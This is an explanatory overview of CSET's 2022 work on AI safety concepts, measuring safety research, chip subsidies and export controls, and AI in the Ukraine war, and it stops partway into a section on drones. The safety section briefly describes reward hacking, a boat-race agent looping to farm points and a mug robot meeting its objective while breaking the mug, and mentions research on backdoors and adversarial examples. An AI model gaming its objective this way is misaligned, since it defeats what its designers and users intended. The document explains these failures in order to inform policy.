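# Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2022: AI safety, chips, Ukraine and China's general AI research

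## What was CSET in 2022, and what did it publish on AI safety?

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research centre in Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service. It studies how new technologies, especially artificial intelligence (AI), affect national and international security, and writes mainly for officials and legislators. It began in January 2019 with a five-year, $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation. Open Philanthropy complained in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) that security officials often mistake technological superiority for safety and so overlook accidents and arms races. It also worried that the new centre might lead to premature regulation.

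Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence agencies' research organisation, directed CSET until he left for a White House post in early 2021. Dewey Murdick, who had run its data science work, led it through 2022, with Helen Toner as director of strategy. By then, CSET's funding for 2019 to 2025 totalled more than $100 million. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy, and the Hewlett Foundation was among the smaller donors.

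After three years, CSET had 53 full-time staff and had produced 165 reports. It also produced surveys, online data tools, testimony to Congress, and translations of Chinese and Russian documents. Its data work relied on the merged corpus, a combined database of scholarly papers that then held just under 240 million documents. Its sources included the citation index Web of Science and China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a large Chinese collection.

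### Three ways for a system to go wrong

CSET's three-year review focused on chips, talent, cybersecurity and China, with no separate chapter on AI safety. The centre's main introduction to the subject was "Key Concepts in AI Safety", a series of short briefs for policymakers by Toner and Tim Rudner, a computer scientist and non-resident fellow. CSET published the fourth brief in December 2021 and the fifth in June 2024, so none appeared in 2022. The series is still relevant to that year because it explains the problems whose literature Toner went on to count.

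The overview that opens the series sorts those problems into three classes. One is robustness, which means that a system stays within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns on San Francisco's roads and then has to cope with snow for the first time in a Boston winter.

Assurance means that human operators can analyse and understand the system. This is difficult with deep neural networks, the kind of model behind most recent progress. An operator can inspect the millions or billions of numbers inside a network and still have little idea why it gave a photograph one label rather than another.

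Specification is the task of conveying to a machine learning system exactly what its designers want it to do. In one well-known failure, a system trained to earn points in a boat-racing video game learned to loop endlessly in a harbour, repeatedly setting its boat on fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race.

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, separate three levels of specification, and they use a robot carrying a mug to do it:

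1. The ideal specification is what the designer really wants. The robot should move the mug from one place to another within a certain time, and break neither the mug nor anything else.
2. The design specification is what the designer actually writes into the system. A learning algorithm needs a number to push up or down, so the designer might reward the robot for keeping its distance from other objects, and penalise it for being slow or for putting the mug in the wrong place.
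3. The revealed specification is what the robot does once it is at work.

Rudner and Toner's sketch of a design specification for the mug robot has terms for distance, speed and location, but none for keeping the mug intact. They do not spell out how the robot fails, but a robot that quickly smashed the mug down in the right spot, clear of other crockery, would fully meet this specification.

Amazon ran into the same gap with a tool that rated job applicants' résumés from one to five stars. The company wanted high ratings for strong candidates, but it trained the model on résumés from people it had already hired, so the model favored résumés like those. It picked up the gender disparity in Amazon's past hiring and marked down phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Engineers on the project discovered this only after several months, which arguably makes it a failure of assurance as well.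 Rudner and Toner worry most about errors like this that are slow to surface. Researchers usually notice in the laboratory when a simulated robot exploits a bug, but a subtly wrong objective may do its damage only at scale.

Rudner and Toner describe three partial remedies. Designers can have a machine imitate people, which suits driving but limits the machine to what people can demonstrate. They can ask people to judge results and have the system learn to predict those judgements. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip this way, from hundreds of comparisons between pairs of videos. Or they can build a system that treats its written objective as one piece of evidence about what is good, an approach called inverse reward design, which has produced more cautious behaviour in experiments. None of these is guaranteed to work, and Rudner and Toner conclude that until research advances, machine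 learning will suit only "narrow, tightly prescribed settings". Eleven months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that people use for a wide range of tasks.

### Counting the research

In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, published in February, Toner and Acharya (2022) set out to measure how much work was going into these problems. The study is the best source for CSET's view of the safety field that year. Ashwin Acharya had been a research analyst at CSET, and Toner was also a critical reader of the centre's July report on general AI in China.

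Toner and Acharya used the Map of Science, an online tool that CSET opened to the public in October 2021. The map groups papers by who cites whom, not by journal or department. *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues, 2021) explains how CSET built the groups. CSET began with 382.8 million records from four databases. Its software treated two records as the same paper if at least three of six features matched (title, abstract, year, authors' surnames, digital identifier, citations). A second pass merged records with near-identical titles and abstracts. That left 237.6 million documents.

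About 55 million of these were articles that both cited other work and were cited themselves, forming a network with some 1.4 billion links. An algorithm then searched for the way of dividing this network into groups that kept the most citations inside groups, relative to chance. Articles with links in only one direction were added afterwards. This produced about 127,000 "research clusters" containing 104.9 million papers, with the papers in each cluster citing one another more than they cite papers in other clusters.

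To decide which clusters were about AI, CSET trained a classifier on papers from the preprint site arXiv, where authors and editors tag each paper by subject. It then ran the classifier on the English-language papers from 2010 onward and searched the Chinese-language papers for AI-related terms, according to CSET's *Creating a Map of Science and Measuring the Role of AI*.

Finding the safety clusters took more judgement. Toner and Acharya looked for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Interpretability research tries to make a model's inner workings intelligible, which helps with assurance. In reward learning, a system works out its objective from people, which is one way to address the specification problem. Toner and Acharya used three earlier overviews of the field to draw up search terms such as "adversarial example" and "inverse reinforcement learning". They left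 out "distributional shift", the technical name for the Boston snow problem, because the phrase is common throughout machine learning.

The search produced 42 clusters in which at least 5 percent of the papers contained a search term and at least half were about AI. The two then read 20 to 30 titles from each, removed clusters on subjects like spelling correction and electronic health records, and kept 13. They read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each of these, large enough to estimate the share of relevant papers to within ten percentage points. They dropped every cluster where that share was below 40 percent, which left eight clusters containing 15,197 papers.

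| Area | Main subject of the cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, almost exclusively | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, poisoned training data, backdoors | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verifying systems | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Making models, especially neural networks, easier to interpret | 3,521 | 86% |
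| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
| Reward learning | Robots learning from people and working with them | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inferring objectives from behaviour and feedback | 1,352 | 81% or 56% |
| Reward learning | People teaching robots and giving them feedback | 435 | 62% or 59% |

The last two rows show two estimates each because the study's main text and appendix give different figures. Both estimates meet the 40 percent threshold, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the choice of clusters.

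The robustness papers are mainly about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system fail. For example, a few innocuous-looking stickers on a stop sign can make software classify it as a speed limit sign. The robustness clusters held almost no papers before 2014, when a founding paper showed an image classifier confidently labeling a school bus as an ostrich. The number of papers grew slowly from around 2015, then rapidly from around 2017. American and Chinese output both rose fast between 2018 and 2020, with the United States still clearly ahead.

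The European Union was a close second to the United States in interpretability, and China was far behind. Toner and Acharya suggest that European privacy law may have helped, because the General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 raised the prospect of a legal right to an explanation of automated decisions. They do not test this explanation.

Research on reward learning grew more slowly, from a larger base in the early 2010s. The United States produced the most, followed by the European Union and then China, although European output had grown relatively little in recent years and Chinese output had risen substantially between 2015 and 2019.

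People tend to remember the study for its estimate that safety research "may make up less than 1 percent" of AI research. Toner and Acharya found nearly 2,000 AI clusters with more than 1.9 million papers, using the same rule that at least half the papers in a cluster be about AI.

### How far to trust the 1 percent

The 15,197 papers are 0.8 percent of the total, but some of them are not about safety. Applying the study's own estimates to each cluster leaves roughly 12,400 to 12,700 safety papers, or about two thirds of a percent.

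The error in the other direction could be much larger. Toner and Acharya acknowledge that many relevant papers are probably in clusters they did not include. If just one in a hundred of the remaining AI papers concerned safety, that would add about 19,000 papers, more than all eight clusters contain, and bring the share to near 2 percent. Nobody checked how many do, so it is safe to conclude from this method that the share is small, but much less certain that it is under 1 percent.

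The rules could wrongly exclude relevant papers. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper that turned general worries about AI into technical problems for engineers, was left out because it belongs to a cluster of 1,268 papers on AI risks and futures, too few of which qualified as AI research. The cluster also includes Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. Toner and Acharya described it in an appendix.

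Reward learning is the weakest of the three categories, as Toner and Acharya acknowledge. Its three clusters all come from research on human-robot interaction, and much of that work aims to make robots more responsive to individual users, without particular attention to safety. Two months earlier, Rudner and Toner had cited an experiment that used human ratings to train an AI system to summarise text. Clusters about robots could easily miss such work. The screening also removed a cluster on language processing in which Toner and Acharya judged 16 percent of the papers relevant, an estimate they called especially tentative.

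Other gaps come from the corpus itself. A paper with no recorded citations or references cannot enter the map at all, and this hits some languages hard: of 12.1 million documents with Japanese titles, Rahkovsky and colleagues could see links for only half a million. Toner and Acharya did repeat some searches in Chinese and found no further clusters. Research that a company keeps to itself is invisible to any such count, a limit that still applies to the corpus today, according to ETO's *Documentation*. (ETO is the Emerging Technology Observatory, which CSET launched in 2022 to run its public data tools.)

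Counting papers also gives another variation on fooling an image classifier the same weight as a paper that opens up a new problem. Toner and Acharya wondered whether the prestige of adversarial examples had drawn people away from neighbouring questions. In a summary of the study for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Acharya (2022) also asked how meaningful the growth was when AI research as a whole was growing rapidly, and whether Chinese researchers understood these areas in the same terms as Western ones.

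CSET has since switched to running a classifier over individual papers, which avoids the problem of scattered work, and it now defines safety more broadly to include unwanted bias. ETO's *AI safety* credits the United States with 11,829 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024, or 21 percent of the world total, and China with 6,772, or 12 percent. Those figures imply around 56,000 articles worldwide in six years, several times the number in the eight clusters. Chinese output grew by 365 percent over the period and American output by 66 percent.

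The new count is also imprecise. Two people at CSET independently labelled the same 256 papers as safety research or not, and agreed on 75 percent of them. The classifier finds about four in five of the papers that human readers would call safety research, and roughly a quarter of the papers it flags are not safety research. Even so, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, with data to the end of 2023, again found that AI safety research was growing fast but remained a small part of AI research.

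*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a count posted on the forum LessWrong, shows faster growth in a narrower sample: papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Safety's share of those papers rose more than 25-fold between 2019 and 2026, and especially sharply between 2023 and 2024. Interpretability is the largest subject in that count, followed by training models for alignment and then adversarial robustness, which was the subject of the largest cluster in CSET's 2022 study.

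## What did CSET say about making chips in America and denying them to China?

AI runs on specialised computer chips, and in 2022 CSET's researchers wrote about paying companies to make more chips in the United States and keeping the best ones out of China. Will Hunt, a research analyst at the centre, studied the subsidies. The CHIPS for America Act had created a subsidy programme for chip factories, known as fabs, at the start of 2021, but Congress had not yet funded it. Hunt expected Congress to reserve $2 billion for older technology and provide another $37 billion without that restriction, and he wanted to work out how the government should spend the $37 billion.

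### Which chips to bring home

Hunt (2022), in *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, gives first priority to logic chips, the processors that do the computing in phones, laptops and data centres. Manufacturers label each generation of chips with a length in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean newer generations. Hunt counts 5 nanometres and below as the leading edge and anything above 16 as legacy. Legacy logic is cheap and durable, and is widely used in cars and weapons. His second priority is DRAM, the working memory that holds data while a processor uses it. He would spend none of the $37 billion on flash memory (which keeps data when the power is off), sensors, analog chips or simpler components, mostly because buyers could find substitutes in a crisis.

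His main argument is about where chips are made. Taiwan had roughly 85 percent of the world's 5-nanometre capacity, South Korea had the rest, and the United States had none. China and Taiwan together had nearly two thirds of legacy logic capacity, and South Korea had half of DRAM capacity. A war over Taiwan would probably cut America off from Chinese and Taiwanese chips altogether. An earthquake could cut off supply temporarily. One in 1999 shut Taiwan's main chipmaking district for six days, and memory prices tripled.

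The 85 percent figure is uncertain, because Hunt's own appendix puts Taiwan's share at 67 percent. The appendix, which draws on an industry database, lists Taiwan with capacity for 360,000 of the world's 539,000 wafers a month at 4 to 5 nanometres. (A wafer is the silicon disc on which a fab builds its chips.) The higher figure may cover only foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, but Hunt doesn't explain the gap. Both counts put American capacity at the leading edge at zero, though Intel had American fabs only about a generation behind.

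Hunt would divide the money like this. TSMC is the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, the dominant foundry.

| Priority | Type of chip | What the money would buy | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leading-edge logic | Four fabs: two for TSMC, one for Intel, one for Samsung | At least $23 billion |
| 2 | DRAM | One large fab, perhaps for the American firm Micron | $5–10 billion |
| 3 | Legacy logic | Two to five fabs | The remaining $4–9 billion |

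To get the $23 billion, Hunt assumed that Americans use a quarter of the world's leading-edge foundry output. That came to 69,000 wafers a month for the 3-nanometre chips due in 2023 and 76,000 for the 2-nanometre chips due in 2025, or about two standard fabs for each generation. He used an industry estimate to put the subsidy needed to attract each fab at $5 billion for the earlier generation and $6 billion for the later one. Allowing for rounding, the totals were $10 billion and $13 billion.

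Hunt split the fabs between companies because a firm that has designed a processor for TSMC's production lines can't quickly move it to Intel's. He used sales of phones, tablets, computers and servers to estimate that TSMC made 55 percent of the leading-edge chips Americans used, Intel 25 percent and Samsung 20 percent. But his four fabs included only two for each generation of chips, so unless the firms built smaller plants, at least one company's customers would still depend on Asia in each generation.

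It is also debatable how much of this is a security need. More than half of the 265 million chips in Hunt's estimate went into phones and tablets. Sensitive uses such as data centres, cars and the military made up about a quarter of logic revenue worldwide, but his data did not separate leading-edge chips from legacy ones. Hunt also argues that, regardless of military demand, waiting would cost more. He estimated that attracting one leading-edge fab took $3–5 billion in 2022 and would take about three times as much in ten years. The proposed DRAM fab is more modest. At 100,000 wafers a month, the smallest economic size, it would add about 6 percent to world capacity, enough for only the most sensitive American uses.

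In February, Hunt (2022) estimated how many foreign-born workers new American fabs would need in *Reshoring Chipmaking Capacity Requires High-Skilled Foreign Talent*. He assumed seven logic fabs with 3,000 workers each and one DRAM fab with 6,000, for a total of 27,000 jobs. At least 3,500 of those would need foreign-born workers. He calculated this by applying the existing share of non-citizens in each occupation to the new jobs, such as 22 percent for engineers and software developers and 11 percent for low-skilled technicians.

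This assumes that new fabs hire the way old ones do, but Hunt thought they would need more foreign workers. America's chip workforce was strong in design but weak in manufacturing, and much of what a TSMC engineer knows comes from years on the factory floor. He proposed a capped visa for experienced Taiwanese and South Korean workers, who could then train Americans. American universities could not fill the gap quickly, and 67 percent of the master's degrees they awarded in the relevant subjects went to foreign students.

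Congress funded chip manufacturing in America in August 2022 through the CHIPS and Science Act. Two months later, the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China.

### The Chinese army's shopping list

CSET had studied the Chinese military's chip purchases in *Silicon Twist*, published in June. Its researchers went through 66,000 purchase records that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies had posted in 2020. They found 24 contracts for 97 individual AI chips, including high-end graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made for drawing images and became the standard tool for training AI. The American companies Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi had designed nearly all of the chips. The researchers found no orders for high-end AI chips from Chinese designers such as Huawei's HiSilicon.

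Probably none of the 97 chips had needed an export licence. American export controls then depended heavily on who was buying and for what purpose, and the Chinese military bought through intermediaries. The researchers identified seven intermediaries, none of them on an American restricted list. If the American government blacklisted these, others could take their place. The military also bought finished AI systems from universities and private companies that themselves used American chips.

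CSET therefore recommended controls based on a chip's technical features, regardless of the buyer, and agreed with allies. It warned that an embargo on all AI chips for China would alienate partners in the region and endanger the American industry. The study is good evidence of a gap in the existing controls, but it doesn't reliably measure how many chips got through, because it found only 97 and secret purchases would not appear in public records.

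### How the October 7 controls work

On October 7, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, switched to controls based on technical features. It did so without first getting allies to adopt the same controls. Officials gave much the same reason for the switch as CSET, saying that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" made it hard to tell a civilian buyer from a military one.

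The text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), sets two thresholds for chips, and a chip must reach both before the control applies:

1. Performance: the number of operations per second, in trillions (TOPS), multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved, must be at least 4,800.
2. Interconnect: the chip must be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions.

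Multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from making a chip look slower by quoting its speed on longer numbers. The interconnect threshold exists because training a large model takes many chips that constantly exchange results.

Nvidia's A100 was a leading AI chip at the time. According to NVIDIA's *A100 Datasheet*, it performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and multiplying 624 by 8 bits gives 4,992. The datasheet also lists a figure twice as high for calculations that skip zeros, but the rule excludes that speedup. The A100's link to other chips runs at 600 gigabytes per second. The control therefore covers the A100, which exceeds the performance threshold by 4 percent and exactly meets the interconnect threshold.

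Anyone sending such a chip to China needed a licence, and BIS would presume against granting one. But factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most American-designed chips, and ordinary export controls cover goods that leave the United States. BIS therefore used the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. If a foreign factory relies on American tools, and the seller knows that the chip is going to China, the sale needs an American licence even if no American company is involved.

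BIS wrote two new versions of this rule, one for advanced chips and one for supercomputers. It also widened an existing version to cover more goods bound for 28 Chinese organisations already on its blacklist, the Entity List. Kevin Wolf, a partner at the law firm Akin Gump and non-resident senior fellow at CSET, ran export controls at the Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017. He wrote *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* with Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank. Rasser and Wolf (2022) point out that every fab uses at least some American equipment, so the chip version of the rule covers every such GPU in the world.

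Other parts of the package depend on how the buyer plans to use the goods. One covers goods for Chinese supercomputers, which BIS defined as systems that can perform at least 100 petaflops at double precision (100 million billion high-precision calculations a second) within 41,600 cubic feet. A little over 5,000 A100s would reach that speed, based on Nvidia's highest figure for the chip's double-precision performance.

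Another part covers goods for advanced fabs in China. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defines these as fabs that make logic chips with three-dimensional transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, DRAM at 18 nanometres or less, or flash memory with 128 layers or more. BIS would normally deny licences for Chinese-owned fabs and judge foreign-owned ones case by case. It also restricted certain chipmaking machines, and parts for China's makers of such machines.

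The last piece required American citizens, residents and companies to get a licence before helping an advanced Chinese fab, even if they were only servicing a foreign machine. Rasser and Wolf call this a "quiet masterstroke", because chipmaking machines are finicky and much of China's progress had come from engineers and executives with American passports or green cards. The Dutch machine maker ASML and the Chinese firm Naura quickly took such staff off the affected work.

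### Three readings from CSET

CSET gave its institutional view in its October 20 newsletter, which described the rules as a significant change in how Washington saw export controls. It linked them to a September speech by Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, who had said the United States should stop settling for a relative advantage in key technologies and seek "as large of a lead as possible". CSET stressed that the rules did not completely ban chip sales to China. The newsletter gave the threshold for flash memory as "more than 128 layers", which wrongly left out memory with exactly 128. The error matters because 128-layer memory was a common product, and Hunt's January brief lists capacity for 1.4 million wafers of it a month.

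Emily Weinstein, a research fellow at CSET and a fellow at the National Bureau of Asian Research (NBR), was less enthusiastic in NBR's 2022 interview, *U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on the PRC*. She predicted "strategic delays or extra costs" for Chinese AI but didn't expect it to halt. She thought only one company, the flash memory maker Yangtze Memory, was at serious risk of closing. She liked pairing subsidies at home with controls abroad, but wanted Washington to avoid the foreign direct product rule as far as possible because countries dislike having their exports governed by another country.

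Wolf and Rasser were the most favourable of the three. They argued in December, in their own names, that the administration had got the scope, the scale and above all the timing right.

### What could go wrong

Rasser and Wolf took the objections seriously, starting with the fact that America had acted alone. Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASM International in the Netherlands could build substitutes for the restricted American machines within months, so China might have them as early as 2023. Rasser and Wolf replied that Washington had already spent nearly two years asking the Dutch and Japanese to join, and that by hurting American companies first it had shown it had "skin in the game". They accepted that this bargaining tactic would work only if the allies then agreed. In NBR's interview, Weinstein worried instead that the more Washington relies on unilateral controls, the less reason allies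 have to think that cooperation will spare them. South Korea concerned her most, although its two big chipmakers had received one-year exemptions for their fabs in China.

The controls also threatened chip companies' revenue. Nvidia disclosed in August 2022 that about $400 million in quarterly sales was at stake, according to Fortune (2023). ASM International expected its sales in China to fall by 40 percent. Chip companies fund research from such sales, so losing too much revenue could weaken the lead the controls were meant to protect. Weinstein wanted the controls to be selective, so that ASML could not sell China its most advanced machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, but could keep selling older ones. Rasser and Wolf suggested that orders from newly built fabs could make up for lost Chinese sales, which would tie the controls to the subsidies Hunt had written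 about.

Critics also expected the controls to push China into making its own chips. Rasser and Wolf agreed that Beijing would try harder, but said it "cannot will its way to autarky". China had missed its 2015 targets by a wide margin, they said, and it lacked skills and components as well as money. They were more worried that foreign companies would redesign their products to avoid American parts, or that China would flood the market for older 28-nanometre chips.

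A subtler objection was that America had moved too soon. The computing needed to train a leading model was doubling about every ten months, so a ban imposed a few years later might have hurt China more. Rasser and Wolf answered that nobody could forecast Chinese progress well enough to time a ban that way, and that researchers might find ways to train models with less computing. They added that a Chinese company could rent computing power abroad, which the rules did not forbid. That supports their case for acting early, but it is also a serious weakness in the controls they were defending.

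### Loopholes, repairs and results

Nvidia took about a month to produce the first workaround. In November 2022 it offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 with similar computing performance but a slower link to other chips (400 gigabytes per second), as Euronews (2022) reported from Reuters. That speed was below one of the two thresholds, so the control did not apply. Weinstein did not strongly object, as long as Nvidia's profits did not come at the expense of national security. Rasser and Wolf said officials would have to watch whether chips with slower links could still train cutting-edge models.

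In October 2023 the administration tightened the rules rather than wait and see. BIS dropped the interconnect threshold, so a chip with the A100's performance now needed a licence however slowly it exchanged data with other chips. It also added a test of performance relative to chip area. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20. In December 2024 the government restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast DRAM that sits beside an AI processor. News of the plan had leaked nearly six months earlier, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply, according to *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress think tank.

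The Trump administration partly loosened this policy in December 2025, when it opened a way to license sales to China of the H200, a far more powerful chip than the A100. But in July 2026 C4ADS, a research group that tracks illicit networks, reported in its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* that denial was still the default for the highest-performance chips, barring approved exceptions. It also found that China continued to obtain restricted chips through smuggling, opaque vendors and resale in other countries, and that the controls still had no permanent basis in law.

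The best evidence that the controls hurt comes from the companies they restrict. The head of DeepSeek, the Chinese lab that released a leading model in early 2025, has said that its problem was bans on chip shipments, never money. Sam Bresnick, a CSET research fellow writing in his own name in Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, calls chip shortages the biggest threat to China's AI ambitions. But DeepSeek trained that model on Nvidia chips, and ByteDance and Alibaba train theirs on advanced American chips in data centres outside China, a gap in the controls that Rasser and Wolf noted in 2022. This evidence fits Weinstein's forecast of delay and extra cost. The length of the delay is a guess, because nobody can observe how fast Chinese labs would have moved without the controls.

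Some evidence also supports the critics who predicted a push for self-sufficiency. McFaul and Bresnick write in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that Beijing has told its AI labs to limit their use of foreign chips, and that the Chinese lab Zhipu reportedly trains models on Huawei's. But China was pursuing self-sufficiency well before 2022, so the controls aren't the only cause.

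McFaul and Bresnick, both at CSET, published that article in April 2026 as a kind of sequel to the June 2022 study. It draws on thousands of Chinese military procurement documents from the previous three years. In May 2025 a military laboratory asked for sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which the controls cover. Another unit wanted 10 million core hours of supercomputer time from a supplier able to provide Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips. Other units asked for systems built on DeepSeek's models, for tasks from translation to commanding groups of unmanned vehicles. American chips can therefore help the Chinese military through those models even when it never buys a chip. These requests do not prove that anything was delivered, however. Many of the documents also require domestic technology, and McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot tell how many American chips the military actually uses.

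## What did CSET's researchers conclude from the war in Ukraine?

After Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022, the United States and its allies responded by cutting off much of Russia's supply of foreign technology. Eight months later, the United States restricted chip exports to China. CSET's researchers commented often that year on the fighting and the export controls against Russia, mainly in articles, interviews, panels and testimony rather than in formal CSET reports.

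Margarita Konaev, CSET's deputy director of analysis, was its main commentator on the fighting. She studies military uses of AI and Russian military innovation. Her CSET profile page, *Margarita Konaev*, lists one CSET report from 2022, about AI and the "Quad" countries (the United States, Australia, Japan and India), and an opinion piece on the invasion for *Foreign Policy*. She relied on public information and acknowledged its weakness. In Brookings' *Terminator on the Battlefield* (2022), the transcript of a November 1 panel, she warned that everyone involved had reasons to exaggerate how advanced the technology was.

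### What analysts had expected

Before the war, Konaev had taken Russia's plans for military AI seriously. She wrote *Russian AI-Enabled Combat Coming to a City Near You* (2019) with Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian drones at the research organisation CNA. They described a project to build a robot for fighting in cities on the chassis of a T-72 tank. They also described the Uran-9, an armed unmanned vehicle the size of a small tank. The Russian military revealed in May 2018 that it had tested the Uran-9, and officials admitted a month later that it had failed on its first mission in Syria.

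Early in the war, Konaev said that she and other analysts had "gotten a lot of things wrong", according to DefenseScoop's *What Russia's invasion of Ukraine is revealing about tech in modern warfare* (2022). Russia had spent 15 years on reforms that included robotics, electronic warfare and AI for command, but she could see little sign of them. Russia had some of the world's most sophisticated electronic warfare equipment, which can jam a drone's signals, yet Ukraine was doing massive damage with cheap, basic drones.

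Konaev argued in Foreign Policy (2022) that any military would have struggled to fight in cities like Mariupol and Kyiv, so Russian incompetence was not the only problem. In *Can Ukraine's Military Keep Winning*, Konaev and Beliakova (2022) credited Ukraine's early success to ambush tactics, Western training and weapons, high morale and good communication. Civilians reported Russian movements by phone and through a chatbot on the messaging app Telegram. The two wrote that tips from residents in the Poltava region helped Ukrainian forces destroy more than 200 pieces of Russian equipment. Their article mentions drones only once and doesn't mention AI.

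### What drones, satellites and AI did

Bendett told the Brookings panel that people flew almost all the drones by remote control. Both sides used them mostly for reconnaissance and for finding artillery targets, and small commercial quadcopters did much of this work near the front. Russia had started the war with few armed drones, so it bought Iranian Shaheds, which can fly hundreds of kilometres to hit fixed targets such as power stations. Konaev added that even drones sold as autonomous usually automated only takeoff, landing and some of the navigation, which she compared to an autopilot.

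Konaev thought the scale and accessibility of satellite pictures were new to war, though the pictures themselves were not. In *How access to satellite images shifts the view of war* (Baraniuk, 2022), she said the pictures had helped challenge disinformation about the invasion.

She thought AI had the most potential in processing battlefield information, because modern armies collect far more data than people can read. Her example was Primer, an American company whose software had reportedly transcribed, translated and analysed unencrypted Russian radio messages. She could not tell which Ukrainian forces were using it, or how much. The host of WNYC's *The Role of AI in the Russia-Ukraine War* cited Will Knight of WIRED, who had written that it wasn't clear whether Ukrainian troops had intercepted the messages at all.

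Konaev was more sceptical about facial recognition. The American company Clearview AI had given Ukraine free use of its software, partly to identify dead Russian soldiers so that officials could contact their families. According to CSET's newsletter, more than 340 Ukrainian officials had reportedly run over 8,600 searches. Konaev doubted that the software could reliably match the faces of people killed in battle to their social media accounts at scale. The number of searches doesn't show how many matches were correct.

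Propagandists also used AI. In March, hackers posted a fake video of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appearing to surrender. CSET (2022) described it as the first deepfake used to spread disinformation during an active conflict, but it was crude and fooled few people for long. Konaev cautioned that analysts know only about the fake accounts that platforms catch.

She thought that AI use in Ukraine might be unprecedented, but that it was still limited and was not determining the course of the war.

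### Why Russia's plans came to so little

Konaev argued that inventing a system is very different from adopting it. An army may have one impressive robot to demonstrate, but it still has to equip ordinary units with it, train them to use it, and persuade soldiers to trust it in combat. She thought bureaucracy, organisation and culture were bigger obstacles than technology.

That is plausible, but in these appearances she offered little direct evidence from inside the Russian military and mostly inferred it from the gap between Russia's plans and its performance. Other analysts gave more specific reasons, which only partly support her. An article in War on the Rocks traced many of Russia's drone losses to training and testing without a realistic opponent, which is an organisational failure. The Arms Control Association's *Learning on the Fly* attributed Russia's cautious use of military drones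 to scarcity, since they were expensive and hard to replace.

Bendett blamed Russia's shortage of armed drones on its manufacturers. Russia knew it needed the drones after seeing them help Azerbaijan win a war in 2020, but its industry could not supply enough. This suggests that production was also a serious barrier.

### The KUB-BLA: did Russia use a drone that picks its own targets?

The KUB-BLA is a small Russian drone that flies into its target and explodes. Its maker, ZALA Aero, is a subsidiary of the arms manufacturer Kalashnikov. In March 2022, WIRED reported the maker's claim that the drone could identify targets using AI. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, found in *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine* that the evidence came mainly from two Kalashnikov press releases.

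One press release advertised a ZALA system for industry and farming called "Artificial Intelligence Visual Identification", with no mention of the KUB-BLA or any military use. The other announced the KUB-BLA in 2019. According to that release, an operator could enter the target's coordinates by hand, or the drone could get them from an image taken by its sensor.

Allen pointed out that the second option, which many people took to mean AI, also describes much simpler weapons. An executive at Rostec, the state company that partly owns Kalashnikov, had compared the KUB-BLA to an Israeli drone called the Orbiter 1K. The Orbiter's operator selects a target from live video, and the drone then stays locked onto it. Pentagon policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that both selects and attacks its targets, so neither the Orbiter nor a heat-seeking missile qualifies.

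Allen had two further reasons for doubt. Kalashnikov had boasted about the KUB-BLA's use in Ukraine and talked openly about its own work on AI weapons, so it would be odd for the company to keep quiet about a success. Kalashnikov would also have needed training data. An image-recognition system learns from large numbers of labelled pictures that resemble the images it will process in use. Satellites can photograph enemy forces in peacetime, but drones rarely get close enough to do so, and satellite pictures can't replace pictures taken from a drone.

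WIRED had acknowledged that nobody knew whether the drone had operated autonomously in Ukraine, but some outlets repeated the story without this caveat. CSET's March newsletter was more careful, calling the AI targeting claims "unconfirmed" and adding that the drones then in use probably needed too much human input to count as lethal autonomous weapons. But it attributed the claims to the KUB-BLA's promotional materials, and Allen's reading was that those materials never clearly made them.

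Allen could not rule out a secret upgrade, and he expected the situation to change. Kalashnikov was already advertising another drone, the Lancet, as able to find and hit targets autonomously. The war was also giving Russia a chance to collect pictures of NATO equipment. Above all, both sides would jam the links between drones and their operators, which would make autonomous drones more attractive.

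### How autonomous drones arrived

Drones soon became far more important. Analysts who visited Ukraine in September 2022 saw an old-fashioned war of tanks, artillery and trenches, they recalled in an article listed by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025). By the summer of 2023, a Ukrainian drone commander was telling them about a new weapon, the first-person-view drone. This cheap quadcopter sends live video to its operator and explodes on its target.

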